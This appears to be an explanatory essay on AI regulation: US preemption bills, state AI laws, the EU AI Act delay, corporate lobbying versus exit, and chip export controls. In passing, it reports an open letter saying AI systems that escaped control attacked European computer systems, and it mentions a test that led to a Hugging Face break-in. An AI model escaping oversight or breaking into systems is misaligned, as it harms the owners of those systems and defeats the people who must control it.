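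In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Violators could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports.

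At that rate, a year-long violation would cost $365 million, which is 73 percent of revenue for a company just above the threshold but only 0.9 percent for one with $40 billion. The European fine grows with turnover, so it still deters the richest companies, while the American penalty mostly deters smaller ones unless a very rich company commits many violations at once.

The two lawmakers introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and accident reporting. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version with what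 she calls a floor, meaning that the federal law would override weaker state laws but not those that protect people better. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

A federal floor would leave companies with some of the patchwork of state laws they complain about. It would also cause arguments about which law is stricter. For example, if federal law required companies to report every accident within 15 days, and a state required reports within three days but only for accidents that injured someone, a court would have to decide which law protects people better.

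### Which pressure changed laws

Colorado weakened its broad 2024 AI act after xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any ruling, the governor signed a milder replacement that relies on notifying people. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC said the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have influenced the state, or it may have had doubts of its own, but in either case xAI could challenge the law without relocating.

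The tech trade group CCIA opposed Connecticut's AI bill at a hearing and then asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it anyway, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. CCIA also claims, based on its own assumptions, that a federal override would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

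Europe also postponed part of its AI law. Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* reports that the Commission proposed later dates for the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, amid growing pressure from business and lobby groups. The main rules will now apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Heads of European companies, which could hardly have left their home market, had also complained that they needed more time. The delay did not change the duties of the companies developing the most advanced models, which have the most money. The same package also adds a ban, from December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

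In these cases, companies achieved more through voice than through exit, and voice worked best before the public was paying attention. OpenAI's paper reached officials when few people outside the industry followed the AI Act. The campaign to override state laws was public and lost by 99 to 1. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the jurisdictions differ in many ways.

Companies sometimes use voice to ask for regulation. A week before his London visit, Altman told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. A company that fears its rivals has good reason to ask for this, since a law would restrict them too. But Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now, who read OpenAI's paper on the AI Act, thought that the company asked for regulation in general but opposed any proposal to make its own safety practices the legal minimum. The best evidence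 that such a company is sincere is its support for a specific rule that would burden it.

### What a departure shows about a rule

On one view, companies' ability to leave leads governments to set weaker rules than their people want, because each government worries about losing investment. Another view, which goes back to Montesquieu's remarks on movable wealth, is that the possibility of departure keeps governments from passing foolish or oppressive rules.

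A company's departure is poor evidence of whether a rule does more harm than good. Suppose a rule would cost the company in the earlier example €2 billion a year in Europe and prevent €3 billion in harm to other people. The company would leave because its European profit is only €1.8 billion, even though the rule does more good than harm. If another rule cost it €0.2 billion and prevented no harm, the company would stay. Its choice depends on how the rule's cost compares with its own profit, not on the benefit to everyone else.

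Companies' ability to leave improves bad rules only if it makes legislators look for less burdensome ways to provide the same protection. Explaining a rule's problems to legislators is more useful for that than leaving. In a 2022 paper, for example, OpenAI argued that developers should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment. This is a sensible point about how a safety rule might backfire, and officials could not have learned it from a company that withdrew its products without explanation.

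Europe might also lose its influence over AI companies that leave and still be exposed to the danger from their systems. According to the open letter that Uuk describes, AI systems that had escaped control attacked European computer systems this year. If their developers had already stopped selling in Europe, the attacks could still have happened, but the Commission could not have threatened the developers' sales there. When a risk crosses borders, a company's departure is therefore worse for the people who stay than a well owner's departure from a shared canal, which at least leaves them more water.

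### Making rules harder to escape

Small countries can give AI companies more reason to stay by pooling their markets under one law. Suppose a company earns €0.15 billion in profit in each of ten countries, and each country has its own AI law that costs €0.2 billion to follow. The company would do better to leave all ten than to comply. If the countries agreed on one law that cost €0.2 billion in total, the company could stay, comply, and keep €1.3 billion. The EU already pools its members' markets this way, and the argument for a single American standard follows the same logic. The dispute in Congress is mostly about how strict that standard should be and whether states may go further.

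Common standards between large markets would also help. A company that has paid for thorough testing in Europe can reuse much of that work elsewhere, so a similar rule in a second market adds little to the company's costs, and the company saves little by leaving either market. The EU is promoting global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and its leaders hope for more cooperation from the new Congress than they have had from Trump.

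Governments can also control the chips that companies need to train advanced models. The United States limits chip exports to hold back China, not to enforce safety rules. Chinese developers got around the limits by renting computing power on restricted chips in data centres abroad, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, now requires some foreign cloud providers to verify where its chips are. A safety regulator with powers similar to the Commerce Department's could follow a company's computing wherever it went.

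Lobbying affects these controls too. Nvidia's chief executive lobbied the Trump administration for months to allow sales of one powerful chip to approved Chinese customers, and the administration agreed in December 2025. By the following November, leaders of both parties in the House wanted to add new chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

Control over computing would matter most for models that a company never sells, because a rule tied to sales might not apply until a model went on the market. A company with no customers in a country could still run tests there like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.
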